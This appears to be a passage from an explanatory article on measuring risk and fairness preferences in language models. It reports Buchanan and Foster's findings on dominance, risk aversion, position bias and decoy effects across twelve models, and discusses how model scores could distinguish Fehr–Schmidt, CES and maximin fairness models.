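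After a correction for position, all twelve models passed the basic test of dominance: they always preferred a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk. All were risk-averse, but their degree of risk aversion varied by a factor of nearly four.

Their answers were much less stable when the presentation changed. When offered two identical portfolios, Gemma 4 31B and Claude 4.6 Sonnet put practically all the probability on one of the two letters. All the open-weight models except Gemma 4 leaned towards the first option. Buchanan and Foster corrected for this by presenting each pair in both orders. Suppose being listed first adds 2 points to a portfolio's score, and the model truly prefers portfolio X to Y by 1 point. X leads by 3 when it is listed first, and Y leads by 1 when it is listed first. Half the difference between these leads is 1 point, which matches the true preference.

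Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others should not change the odds between those two, but it did for every model. Buchanan and Foster use an index that is 1 when the odds stay the same and falls towards 0 as they change. Gemma 4 had the lowest value, 0.122, which means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest, 0.920, which means they changed by about 17%.

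This ranking partly reflects how widely each model spreads its scores. One extra percentage point of return adds 1.48 points of score for Gemma 4 but 0.039 for the small Llama, so the same shift in preference looks far larger in Gemma's odds. Dividing the changes by these figures gives roughly 1.8 percentage points of return for Gemma and 4.1 for Llama, which reverses the ranking. The conversion is approximate because it starts from an average index, but it suggests that odds alone may not show which model's preferences are more stable.

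Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of preference is fairly stable but its strength is not, and that the instability appears only when two options are nearly equal in value. This is less reassuring for fairness research, where many of the informative choices are near-ties. For example, a linear altruist with b = 1/2 could choose between (50, 50) and (60, 40) based entirely on which option is presented first.

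Scores could also provide more information about such choices than the sampled answers do. If a model always picks the even split and its scores are proportional to utility, linear altruism with b = 1/2 predicts no difference in score between (50, 50) and any other division. Under Fehr–Schmidt with β = 0.6, (50, 50) is better than (60, 40) by 2 and better than (80, 20) by 6, a ratio of three. Under CES with b = 1/2 and r = 1/2, the differences are about 0.5 and 5, a ratio of ten. The scores would then distinguish the three formulas in a constant-sum game, where the sampled answers alone can't separate Fehr–Schmidt from CES. The maximin–efficiency model with λ = 0.8 and δ = 0.5 also gives differences of 2 and 6, so separating it from Fehr–Schmidt would still require options that put the chooser behind.

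The test with an added option also carries over. An experimenter could add (70, 10) to a choice between (100, 20) and (80, 50). The new option is worse than both for anyone whose w_ahead lies between 0 and 1. Under the logit rule, adding it should not change the odds between the original two. There is reason to expect that it will, since in List's experiment with people, adding the option to take a dollar changed how much dictators gave.

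Buchanan and Foster did not test allocation choices, and all their models answered without writing out their reasoning first. The three models that Abels and colleagues studied did reason before answering the battery. Once a model has written reasoning that favors an option, the probability it assigns to that option will usually be close to 1, and the variation comes from differences in the reasoning it writes each time. To recover graded preferences from such a model, a researcher would have to sample many lines of reasoning for each choice and average the resulting probabilities.
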